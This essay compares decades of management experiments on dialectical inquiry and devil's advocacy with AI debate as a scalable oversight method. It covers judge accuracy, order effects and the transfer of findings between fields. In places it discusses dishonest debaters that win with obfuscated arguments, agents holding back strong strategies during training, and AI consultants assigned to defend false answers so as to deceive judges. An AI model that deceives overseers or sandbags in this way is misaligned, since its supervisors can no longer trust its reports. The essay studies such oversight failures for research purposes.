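# What management experiments on dialectical inquiry predict about AI debate as oversight

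## Structured conflict in management and debate between AI systems

Structured conflict is any procedure that requires disagreement as part of making a decision, such as appointing a critic or having two groups write rival plans. Management researchers have studied such procedures since 1969, when Richard Mason published *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, and have compared them with the advice of a single expert and with ordinary group discussion. In AI debate, an idea from 2018, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which of them is right. Both approaches rest on the hope that people decide better after hearing opposing arguments. Management researchers tested that hope on students and executives for decades before AI systems could argue in ordinary language, so their findings yield predictions about AI debate,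 provided that the procedures and the people in them are similar enough.

### The management procedures

A company's plan rests on beliefs about customers, competitors and costs that its planners may never have stated. Mason thought a good planning method should expose those beliefs so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. He proposed dialectical inquiry, in which planners set a plan against a counterplan built on opposing assumptions. He first tried it with the executives of an abrasives company. The name goes back to Hegel. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes the pattern as a thesis that meets its antithesis and gives way to a synthesis. Both sides are supposed to work from the same data, so that the dispute is about their assumptions.

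Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams*, a course for managers, gives the steps of dialectical inquiry. A proposal group writes a plan, lists its key assumptions and hands the list to a counter-proposal group. That group looks for a plausible counter-assumption to each one and builds its own plan from those it finds. Both groups then present to a review group, which includes the senior manager, and probe the weak points of each other's plans. When the arguments begin to repeat, a facilitator stops the debate. All the groups then work together to discard the assumptions that did not survive the debate, devise simple tests to settle some of those still in dispute, and write a new plan.

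In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan without offering an alternative. The critic looks for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies and presents them in a written report or in a live session that the decision makers watch. The decision makers then accept the plan, modify it or send it back. Richard Cosier, one of the main experimenters in the field, argued in 1981 that the fundamental difference between the two methods is that only dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action. He thought a critique alone might bring the same benefits, in which case developing a counterplan would add nothing.

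Researchers usually compare these methods with one of two procedures without built-in opposition. In the expert approach, one adviser gives the decision maker a single plan. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, call such approaches "nonconflictual" and report that both conflict techniques had outperformed them in past research. In the consensus approach, a group discusses freely and seeks a decision that all members can accept. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, lists the usual failings of groups that seek consensus without a set procedure: some members take little part, the group settles on a choice before exploring others, and nobody examines the ideas critically.

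### Debate as a way to supervise AI systems

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People rate or compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This method depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how that ability runs out. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognise when certain others are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check. These tasks include ordinary professional work. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety argument for debate in 2025, it had in mind research tasks of 5 to 15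 working days.

If people cannot find the flaws, another AI system might. But its criticism may also be mistaken and need a rebuttal, which may itself need a rebuttal. Irving and colleagues extended this exchange into a debate. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the developers train both agents by having them play this game many times. After training, the developers can use an agent's opening answer without holding the debate.

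"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped after the first remark about the passport would have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one agent can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing every merit of Alaska and Bali, so it can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

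The case for AI debate as oversight depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where the claim holds, honesty is an agent's best strategy for winning, since its opponent can expose a falsehood more easily than the agent can defend one. Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds in any given setting as a question for experiment.

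They also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Replace the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If *H* answers questions alone, it can handle the class of problems known as P. If one agent supplies a supporting argument *x* and *H* only has to check it, the reach grows to NP, the questions for which some *x* exists that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) come out true. Add an opponent, and the condition becomes

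∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or in words: there is an argument *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With a number of turns that grows polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ whole numbers, a little over a million. It must also state the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is also false, and the opponent names a false one. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is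 prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total with only twenty additions and one primality test.

The proof assumes that both agents play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. The opponent in the counting game must always know which half is false. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the 2018 framework could require the honest side to take an exponential number of computing steps, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. A related problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible computation. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot name the flaw loses, so a dishonest agent can win with such an argument and the central claim fails. UK AISI's sketch therefore makes debate conditional on a protocol that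 removes obfuscated arguments, on evidence that the agents do not hold back strong strategies during training, and on human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough. The management experiments can inform only the condition about human judgement, because they concern what people do with conflicting advice, and company planners and critics, unlike AI debaters, have not been trained over millions of rounds.

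Irving and colleagues ran one formal experiment, without human participants. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program committed to rival labels and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. The programs could see the whole image and the judge could not, an arrangement called information asymmetry. The experiment deliberately used this advantage as a substitute for superior reasoning, because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. For evidence about human judges, the paper cites courtrooms, where experts explain technical matters to juries with no training in them. Planning meetings are a less obvious comparison, but researchers have run controlled experiments on them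 for half a century.

### How the procedures match

Experimenters have since built several protocols around the 2018 idea. In two-sided debate, two AI systems defend different answers before a judge. In proposer-critic debate, one system gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer with no opponent. In direct answering, the judge gets no help, which provides a baseline for measuring what the other protocols add. A few experiments also replace the single judge with a panel that deliberates.

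A hypothetical case shows how these correspond to the management procedures. An AI system that maintains a hospital's scheduling software proposes new rules for assigning operating theatres, and claims they will reduce cancelled operations without delaying urgent patients. The operations manager has to approve or reject the change but cannot read the code.

| Management procedure | AI protocol | The hospital case |
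|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry (plan and counterplan) | Two-sided debate | One AI system argues for the new rules. Another argues for keeping the present ones, on the assumption that operations often run longer than surgeons estimate. The manager reads both and picks a side. |
| Devil's advocacy (plan and critique) | Proposer-critic debate | One AI system argues for the new rules. Another checks them and reports that they treat every surgeon's estimate as exact. It proposes no other schedule. |
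| Expert approach (one plan, one adviser) | Consultancy | The AI system that wrote the rules explains why they are safe. No other system comments. |
| No aid | Direct answering | The manager reads a description of the change and decides alone. |
| Consensus approach | Deliberating panel | Five managers discuss the change and look for a decision that all of them can accept. |

The rows do not match equally well. Dialectical inquiry ends in a new plan, while two-sided debate ends in a verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each judge chose between a true statement and a false one. A hospital manager judging in that format could not choose to apply the new rules to planned surgery only. The debaters' incentives also differ. In the 2018 debate game of Irving and colleagues, an agent that changes its argument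 halfway loses. They conceded that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. That learning is the purpose of dialectical inquiry, which follows the confrontation with joint work that two-sided debate lacks.

Devil's advocacy is a closer match to proposer-critic debate, but a devil's advocate is assigned to attack. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. If such a critic endorses the hospital's new rules, the manager learns something, whereas an appointed opponent would have objected anyway.

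Consultancy comes in two versions. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant a side, so it defended the false statement in half of the sessions, and the judge could question it. Elasky and colleagues used what they call open consultancy, in which the system argues for an answer it produced itself. A planning expert who recommends their own plan is closer to open consultancy. Comparing debate with the assigned version will tend to overstate debate's advantage, because a consultant forced to defend a falsehood gives poor advice.

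Direct answering can refer to two different measurements. In Carro and colleagues' description, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and chooses unaided. Elasky and colleagues instead have the judge model solve the whole problem from scratch, to gauge its difficulty. In the hospital example, the judge would assess the proposed rules under the first definition and write its own under the second. Elasky and colleagues' nearest equivalent to an unaided decision is a condition in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no arguments about it. Control groups in management experiments are not always unaided either. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, let their control teams organise the discussion however they liked, which puts those teams closer to the consensus row.

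Consensus, as used in the management studies, has the loosest match in the AI debate research. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three to seven judges, but the judges deliberated after seeing a debate. In the management studies, groups discuss freely instead of going through structured conflict.

### Passive and active participation

The management experiments also differ in how the deciders take part. In passive studies a person reads or watches conflicting advice and then decides, while in active studies the deciders argue among themselves. Chanin and Shapiro's experiment was clearly active. In it, 200 business students in 51 teams ran simulated companies through twelve quarterly decisions. In the teams that used dialectical inquiry, three vice presidents each wrote a conflicting plan, defended it and then helped write the final one. In the experiments by Cosier and his associates,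 subjects predicted companies' price-earnings ratios from a few figures, such as inventory turnover and the ratio of debt to equity, and the experimenters compared how well they predicted under dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and the expert approach. Fjermestad puts these cue-prediction experiments in a separate category, but their subjects received advice, as in the passive studies.

Fjermestad's review is the widest survey of this work, covering 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's and including Charles Schwenk's earlier meta-analysis. He found that case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy, and that the results depend on whether participation was active or passive. The field studies also involved mostly practising managers and included leaders, while the experiments used mostly students and left leadership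 out.

The field studies and the experiments also provide different kinds of evidence. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin observed in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) that field studies had reported generally positive reactions to the method without showing that it produced better plans. In their own controlled study, dialectical inquiry generally did not lead to significantly better objective performance than the alternatives. Executives may well value a debate about their assumptions, but their approval does not show that it helped them more than a plain critique would have. Although the experiments used students and simplified tasks, they deserve more weight in judging which method leads to more correct decisions.

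Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the outcome. Partly for this reason, they doubted that earlier management experiments had implemented either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy properly. Researchers on AI debate have also encountered order effects and design their experiments to account for them. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time and also ran every debate with the arguments in swapped order, because earlier work had suggested that a judge may favour whoever speaks second.

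A judge in an AI debate is normally a passive reader of a transcript, with no plan to defend and no part in the argument. Some protocols let the judge ask questions, but Elasky and colleagues dropped this feature after finding no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs. The passive management studies are therefore the closer match for a lone judge. They belong to the experimental literature, which is where the preference for devil's advocacy comes from. Active studies become relevant when several judges deliberate, or when an organisation has its own staff argue over an AI system's proposal.

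### What a transfer has to assume

No known study has run a management procedure and its AI counterpart with the same judges on the same task. Any prediction that passes from one field to the other is an inference, and it needs four things to be true:

- The judges are similar, in that people in a planning experiment and the judges of an AI debate use conflicting advice in much the same way.
- The tasks are similar enough that opposition can expose the same sorts of error.
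- Success in one field is comparable with success in the other.
- The advisers have similar abilities and similar motives.

The first assumption is reasonable when the judge is a person, though a student forecasting share prices and a professional supervising an AI system may differ in how much they care about the result. But many AI debate experiments use a weaker language model as the judge, and findings about human readers may not apply to a model. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on the same material and found that debate improved people's accuracy but gave most of the models no comparable gain.

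The tasks differ more. Dialectical inquiry was meant for what Simko calls ill-structured problems, where the answer depends on how one frames the question. For example, a falling market share might call for reorganisation or for a better-motivated sales force. AI debate experiments mostly use questions with a known answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. Cue-prediction experiments also have a correct answer, in their case a number. But a forecast from a few financial ratios gives a critic little specific to challenge, whereas a critic of a computer program can produce an input on which it fails. If opposition works by exposing checkable errors, the cue-prediction experiments may understate how much it can help the judge of an AI debate.

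AI debate experiments and management experiments use different measures because their tasks differ. In AI debate, judge accuracy is the share of a judge's decisions that match a known correct answer. Management researchers often have no such answer, so they rely on decision quality, meaning outside assessors' rating of a plan or the plan's result in a simulation. Chanin and Shapiro measured profit, return on investment and rank among competing firms. A procedure could raise a team's profit by making its members study the business harder, but that would be little evidence about whether a reader can pick the true statement out of two. Measures also vary among AI experiments. Elasky and colleagues scored performance on correct and incorrect answers separately and averaged the two, since plain accuracy can reward a judge who approves nearly everything.

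The assumption about advisers fits AI debate least well. Students in a business game argue with their equals, whereas AI debate is designed for debaters who are more capable than the judge. The gap can be very wide. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles alone and the judge solved 12.5%. An adviser that far ahead can find errors that no colleague would have found, but it can also build a misleading case that the judge cannot refute. The incentives differ too. Chanin and Shapiro gave each student a personal stake in the team's results, so even the fiercest critic gained from a good final plan, while an agent in the 2018 proposal gains only if the judge rules in its favor.

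## How conflicting advice affects a single reader's accuracy

Between 1978 and 1984, Richard Cosier, Charles Schwenk and their colleagues ran a series of passive experiments with students and professional planners, each working alone. Some received a plan and a counterplan, some a plan and a critique, and some a single expert's plan. In several studies, a control group received no advice. The experimenters scored each person's predictions, profits or written recommendations. A critique generally helped readers as much as a counterplan, and sometimes more. Readers given two opposing plans often did no better than those given a single expert's plan.

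### Predicting from cues

Many of these experiments used cue-based prediction, in which the subject sees a few figures, called cues, and estimates a related quantity, called the criterion. Simko gives the example of a petrochemical company whose market share (the criterion) depends partly on the price of crude oil (a cue). The cues predict the criterion imperfectly, and the experimenter decides how closely they are related when constructing the data. Over a series of trials, the subject tries to work out how much weight to give each cue.

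Cosier, Ruble and Aplin used a task of this kind in the first of the two experiments in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*. By Simko's account, 84 MBA students worked through three sets of trials with advice. In the high-conflict trials, the advice consisted of opposing predictions that the researchers had prepared. In the low-conflict trials, the predictions more or less agreed. The students thought the conflicting advice was more helpful, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their own predictions.

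The experiment drew on the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person sees the world through cues as if through a lens. Later psychologists turned the model into an equation, which shows how advice can teach people something and still leave their accuracy unchanged:

*r* = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the person's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their predictions and the true values.
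- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the true values and the best predictions that a linear formula can make from the cues.
- *R*ₛ is the person's consistency: the correlation between their predictions and the linear formula that best reproduces those predictions from the cues. Someone who always weighs the cues in the same way scores close to 1.
- *G* is the person's knowledge of the task: the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. It is high when the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
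- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the true values and of the predictions that the two formulas fail to explain. It is positive if the person has noticed a real pattern that a linear formula misses, for example that debt matters only above a certain level.

The equation follows from splitting the true values and the predictions each into a part that the cues explain and a remainder. If both sets are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the explained part of the true values has a standard deviation of *R*ₑ and the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − *R*ₑ²). For the predictions, *R*ₛ replaces *R*ₑ. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so they are also uncorrelated with the explained parts. This leaves only two terms in the correlation between predictions and true values, *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ from the explained parts and the term with *C* from the remainders.

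Suppose that *R*ₑ is 0.8, so the cues account for 64% of the variation in the criterion, and that *C* is zero. A student who reads a single plan learns the right weights fairly well (*G* = 0.9) and applies them fairly steadily (*R*ₛ = 0.9). The student's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. A classmate who reads a plan and a counterplan learns the weights perfectly (*G* = 1.0) but wavers from trial to trial between the two ways of reading the figures, which lowers *R*ₛ to 0.8. The classmate's accuracy is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.640, slightly worse than the student's despite the classmate's better knowledge of the task. The information in the cues limits both of them to an accuracy of at most 0.8.

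The result with the 84 students would fit this pattern, but it would also fit advice that changed neither knowledge nor consistency. Telling these apart would require comparing *G* and *R*ₛ between the high-conflict and low-conflict trials. Another limit is that correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so a person whose every estimate is five points too high can still have an *r* of 1. It measures how well someone tells high cases from low ones, which is fairly close to what a judge does when choosing the better of two answers.

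The price-earnings experiments applied the same approach to company finances. Subjects saw inventory turnover, the ratio of debt to equity, and the current ratio, which measures whether a company can pay its short-term bills. Cosier (1978) compared how a single plan, a critique and a counterplan affected prediction accuracy. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) made the same comparison, with 96 undergraduates according to Simko. Chanin and Shapiro, who thought the laboratory was the wrong place to compare these methods, summarised this line of work as finding that dialectical inquiry performed worse than devil's advocacy and the expert approach, or at best equally well.

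Schwenk and Cosier's explanation is that two contradictory plans encourage the reader to pick one and accept its assumptions. A critique casts doubt on the expert's assumptions without offering another plan, so the reader may go back to the data and form better assumptions. This explanation depends on the reader having access to the data, which the subjects had because they could see the cues.

Critiques did not outperform counterplans in every experiment. In *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier varied the difficulty of the subjects' goals and had them make decisions in three contexts. Across all three, the critique and the counterplan did not differ significantly. The performance of subjects who received a counterplan appeared to depend on the context and on the order in which they met the contexts. An average across contexts can therefore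 hide some where a counterplan works well and others where it works badly.

Schwenk's 1982 experiment, which Simko describes as a return to the price-earnings task with undergraduates, came closest to isolating the useful ingredient. Schwenk added a treatment in which subjects received both a critique and a counterplan. With this addition, the experiment covered every combination of the two:

| | No critique | Critique |
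|---|---|---|
| **No counterplan** | Expert approach | Devil's advocacy |
| **Counterplan** | Dialectical inquiry | Combined treatment |

Readers in both treatments that included a critique did better than readers in both treatments that lacked one. This suggests that readers gained from seeing someone attack the plan's reasoning, whether or not they also saw an alternative. Simko reports the direction of the result but not its size, so the experiment is better evidence that a critique helps than of how much it helps.

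### Running a shop and writing a plan

The second experiment by Cosier, Ruble and Aplin used a broader task than predicting a ratio. The 108 undergraduates, again by Simko's count, each managed a simulated shop that sold two products, and made eight rounds of decisions on price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. They did not know that the researchers had built three markets that behaved differently. After the second round, the students began to receive a plan with a counterplan, a plan with a critique, a single plan, or nothing, depending on their group. The researchers compared the groups' profits at the end.

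Students who received a critique earned more than those who received a counterplan or a single plan in all three markets, but they earned more than students without advice in only two. The comparison with unaided students matters because students with a critique could earn more than those with only an expert's plan simply because the critique undid harm that the plan had caused. In the other market, the plan and critique together apparently gave students no advantage over using their own judgement. The groups may also have been small, with nine students per type of advice in each market if each student worked in a single market and the researchers divided the students evenly.

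Cosier and his colleagues concluded from this experiment that conflict seemed valuable but that a counterplan might not be the best way to introduce it. The result is more encouraging than their cue experiment, in which opposing predictions had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the shop managers who did best saw reasons to doubt a particular plan rather than the conflicting predictions shown to the MBA students.

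Professional planners showed a similar pattern. Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, recruited 32 planners from the United Way of America, a network of charities, and randomly assigned them to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. Each planner received a case and a committee report by post and wrote a plan in response. Judges generally rated the dialectical inquiry plans below the rest. They thought these plans were too cautious and rated the level of risk in the devil's advocacy plans as significantly more appropriate.

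The planners may have been cautious because they could not tell which of two confident, incompatible reports was right, and so chose whatever seemed least likely to go badly wrong under either. This is only a guess, and the sample was small, with just eight planners in each condition if they were split evenly. The study is still valuable because its subjects did this kind of work for a living, which makes it harder to dismiss the weak results for counterplans as peculiar to students.

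Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, tested how advice changes a reader's thinking. Subjects read a case about a company, listed alternative strategies and made recommendations. A control group worked without help. The others received an expert's report alone, with a critique or with a counterplan, either in writing or on videotape. The critique reduced the report's influence on final recommendations, but the counterplan did not. Among subjects who received written material, those given the critique also listed more alternative strategies than those given the counterplan or the report alone.

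The controls did better on one measure, producing more alternatives for functional areas (departments such as marketing or finance) than the groups given the written critique, the videotaped counterplan or the videotaped expert report. Advice can evidently narrow people's thinking in one respect while widening it in another. An experiment with no unaided group can't show this.

It is also uncertain whether readers benefit when a critique weakens an expert's influence, since the expert may be right. Suppose a reader must accept or reject each of an adviser's recommendations, 80% of which are correct. If the reader follows 90% of the recommendations, good or bad, 74% of the decisions will be correct. If criticism lowers that rate to 60% for good and bad recommendations alike, only 56% of the decisions will be correct. But if criticism leads the reader to accept 85% of the good recommendations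 and only 40% of the bad ones, 80% of the decisions will be correct. The 1984 experiment showed that a critique can reduce an expert's influence on a reader, but its task had no single correct answer, so it could not show whether readers resisted bad advice more than good advice.

### Schwenk's meta-analyses

By the late 1980s, reviewers disagreed about what the experiments showed. In a traditional review, the reviewer reads each study's conclusion and forms an overall impression, which tends to undervalue small experiments that each fall short of statistical significance. A meta-analysis converts every result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and pools them. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, applied this method to a disputed set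 of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. He published another meta-analysis in 1990.

Together, the meta-analyses support devil's advocacy over the expert approach. They do not show that dialectical inquiry beats the expert approach on ill-structured tasks. They also do not show that devil's advocacy is better than dialectical inquiry, or the reverse.

These findings can all hold together. A critique can reliably beat a single expert while a counterplan does not reliably differ from either, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique improves on the expert approach by 0.30 on the common scale, a counterplan improves on it by 0.15, and every comparison has a margin of error of 0.24. The critique's advantage over the expert is then statistically reliable, but the counterplan's advantage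 is not, and neither is the 0.15 gap between critique and counterplan. The experiments would produce all three findings even though the counterplan helped somewhat.

The meta-analyses support adding a critic to a lone expert fairly well, but their support for preferring a critic to a rival planner is weaker. The evidence for that preference comes more from individual experiments, especially Schwenk's in 1982 and 1984. Those two experiments also suggest that critiques help because they attack the plan's reasoning.

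### Whether two written plans amount to dialectical inquiry

Supporters of dialectical inquiry replied that the experiments had tested something else, in an argument that ran for several years in the *Academy of Management Review*. One of them, Ian Mitroff, had developed the method further with Richard Mason. In a 1982 passage that Simko quotes, Mitroff wrote that they had never meant it as a way to select the best option from a fixed set. They saw it as a learning process in which people with a stake in the outcome argue heatedly and discover options that nobody had proposed. By that standard, a student who reads two short plans and writes down a number has not taken part in dialectical inquiry.

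Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, objected more specifically that Cosier and his associates had left out structured debate and critique, which Chanin considered a major component of the method. They had also applied a technique designed for ill-structured problems to financial predictions, which are well structured. Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984), in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*, questioned whether conflict among group members is comparable with conflict inside one person's head. In their own experiment, teams that argued over rival plans outperformed teams that used devil's advocacy.

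The sharpest criticism concerned Schwenk's combined treatment, which added a critique to dialectical inquiry. In a passage that Simko quotes, Chanin and Shapiro pointed out that the experimenters gave a critique to the devil's advocacy subjects but not to the dialectical inquiry subjects. They argued that proper dialectical inquiry already includes criticism of both plans, so Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel" by adding it. If they are right, the combined treatment's success supports dialectical inquiry, and the poor results came from a version that lacked this essential criticism.

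In 1981 Cosier defended laboratory experiments, writing that strategic planning needed more controlled studies and asking where medicine would be if doctors dismissed all research without "real" subjects in "real" settings. Even Chanin and colleagues, who disagreed with Cosier about the merits of dialectical inquiry, noted that the field studies had no control groups and reported no statistics. Mitroff replied that dialectical inquiry might be best for uncovering new alternatives, and experiments for choosing among them once the list was reasonably complete.

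The objection is a good defence of dialectical inquiry in companies. It matters less for AI debate, because several features that make the experiments a poor test of Mason's method also make them more like AI oversight. A judge in a two-sided debate chooses from a fixed set of answers. In most AI debate experiments one answer is known to be correct, so the task is well structured in the sense that Chanin complained about. The judge also usually reads alone, so the relevant conflict is within one person's mind.

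The original method also had decision makers watch a dispute. In Mason's first field study, as Simko describes it, Mason presented both sides while the executives watched, and they then wrote a new plan. Mitroff and a co-author wrote in 1975 of a decision maker who learns by witnessing a confrontation between experts. In the written experiments, the plan's author and the counterplan's author never replied to each other, whereas AI debaters normally do after their opening statements. The results for plan and counterplan are therefore evidence about a debate that stops after the opening statements. Schwenk's combined treatment is closer to a full debate, although its subjects did not see the planner answer the critique.

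Schweiger and Finger considered the findings from cue-based prediction equivocal. The possible order effects in their own results are a further problem, whichever side is right about the definition. When subjects read a plan and a counterplan, an experimenter can control for order by showing half of them the plan first and the other half the counterplan first. This is harder to do with a critique, because it makes little sense before the plan it attacks. If readers give extra weight to whatever they read last, a critique would reduce an expert's influence even if its arguments were poor. This could explain some of the apparent advantage of devil's advocacy, perhaps including the effect that Schwenk found in 1984.

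### Predictions for AI judges

The predictions below assume that AI judges, or people judging AI systems, use conflicting advice roughly as the readers in these experiments did.

If the benefit comes from criticism, two-sided debate should help a judge mainly through its rebuttals. Two opening statements with no replies should improve judge accuracy little or not at all over consultancy. A test could show some judges only the opening statements and others the full debate. Judges who see the full debate should be more accurate, provided that the extra rounds attack specific claims rather than just repeat each side's case. Proposer-critic debate should also improve accuracy over consultancy, because it includes criticism. The management experiments give no strong reason to expect a large difference between proposer-critic debate and two-sided debate once both contain real criticism.

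Schwenk and Cosier thought a critique helped because it sent readers back to the data. An AI judge who cannot see the evidence has less to go back to, and one who can check nothing can only decide whether to believe the critique. Criticism should therefore help most when the judge can check at least some of what the critic points out, for instance by reading a quoted passage or running a failing test.

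The lens model implies that the benefit also depends on how consistently the judge applies what it has learned. Suppose that after consultancy a judge's understanding would produce the right verdict in 85% of cases, but random slips reverse 5% of its verdicts, so its accuracy is 81.5%. If debate raises the first figure to 90%, but the conflicting arguments also raise the share of reversed verdicts to 15%, accuracy falls to 78% even though the judge understands more. Weaker models seem more likely than people to lose accuracy this way, which might partly explain why Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but gave most models no comparable gain. Researchers could test this by showing each judge the same debate several times and checking whether those whose verdicts change most often gain least from debate.

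Criticism could also do harm when the first adviser is usually right. A critic that makes the judge doubt correct and incorrect answers equally will lead it to reject many correct ones, as in the example of the reader who followed the adviser only 60% of the time. Experiments with assigned consultancy would not reveal this harm. Half of the consultants defend the false answer, so a judge who trusts them all equally is right half of the time, no matter how much it trusts them. Open consultancy is a fairer test when the system is right more than half of the time. Scoring correct and incorrect answers separately, as Elasky and colleagues did, would then reveal the harm.

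The cautious plans of the United Way planners suggest that two equally persuasive debaters should push a judge's reported probability towards 50%, even when the judge would have been confidently right after reading one honest adviser. A judge who must choose one of two answers cannot compromise in this way. The lost confidence would show up under a scoring rule that rewards justified confidence, but might not show up in a count of correct verdicts.

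Order effects should also appear, and should be largest when the judge cannot check the arguments and has little other information. In two-sided debate, researchers can measure them by swapping the debaters' positions, as Carro and colleagues did. In proposer-critic debate, they could let the proposer reply to the critic in half of the trials. If the critic's influence on the judge mostly disappears when the proposer speaks last, much of that influence came from speaking last. If the influence persists after replies that don't answer the criticism but disappears after replies that do, the judge is responding to the argument.

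## Judge accuracy when two AI systems argue for opposing answers

The management experiments gave little reason to expect people who read two opposing plans to decide better than people who read one expert's plan. In most AI experiments, however, judges who heard two debaters chose the correct answer more often than judges who heard a single AI adviser, a setup called consultancy. But the experimenters made the consultant defend the false answer in half of the sessions. Debate's advantage over direct answering is less reliable, and has been clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

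### Early experiments on reading comprehension

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of these texts are science-fiction stories, which suit these experiments because judges can rarely use general knowledge to work out what happens in an unfamiliar story. For each question, the experimenters usually kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

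At first, people wrote the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer and pick short extracts from the story as evidence. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Workers who also saw the extracts did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments to the extracts brought no further improvement. The researchers suspected that the arguments did not help because neither writer had replied to the other.

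Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were correct 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the opening arguments were correct 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. The differences were not statistically significant and gave no sign that debate helped.

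Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the setup by hiding the story from the judge, except for short quotations the debaters chose to reveal, and by recruiting mostly experienced competitive debaters. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04). When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

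GPT-4's weakness at defending false answers helps to explain the difference, since an opponent adds little if the judge can already spot a dishonest adviser. Human consultants who defended the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the false answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the true one.

A year later, AI debaters were good enough to produce a clear benefit. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story and gave the debaters a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. They measured all three conditions with human judges and with AI judges:

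| Condition | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Two-sided debate | 88% | 76% |

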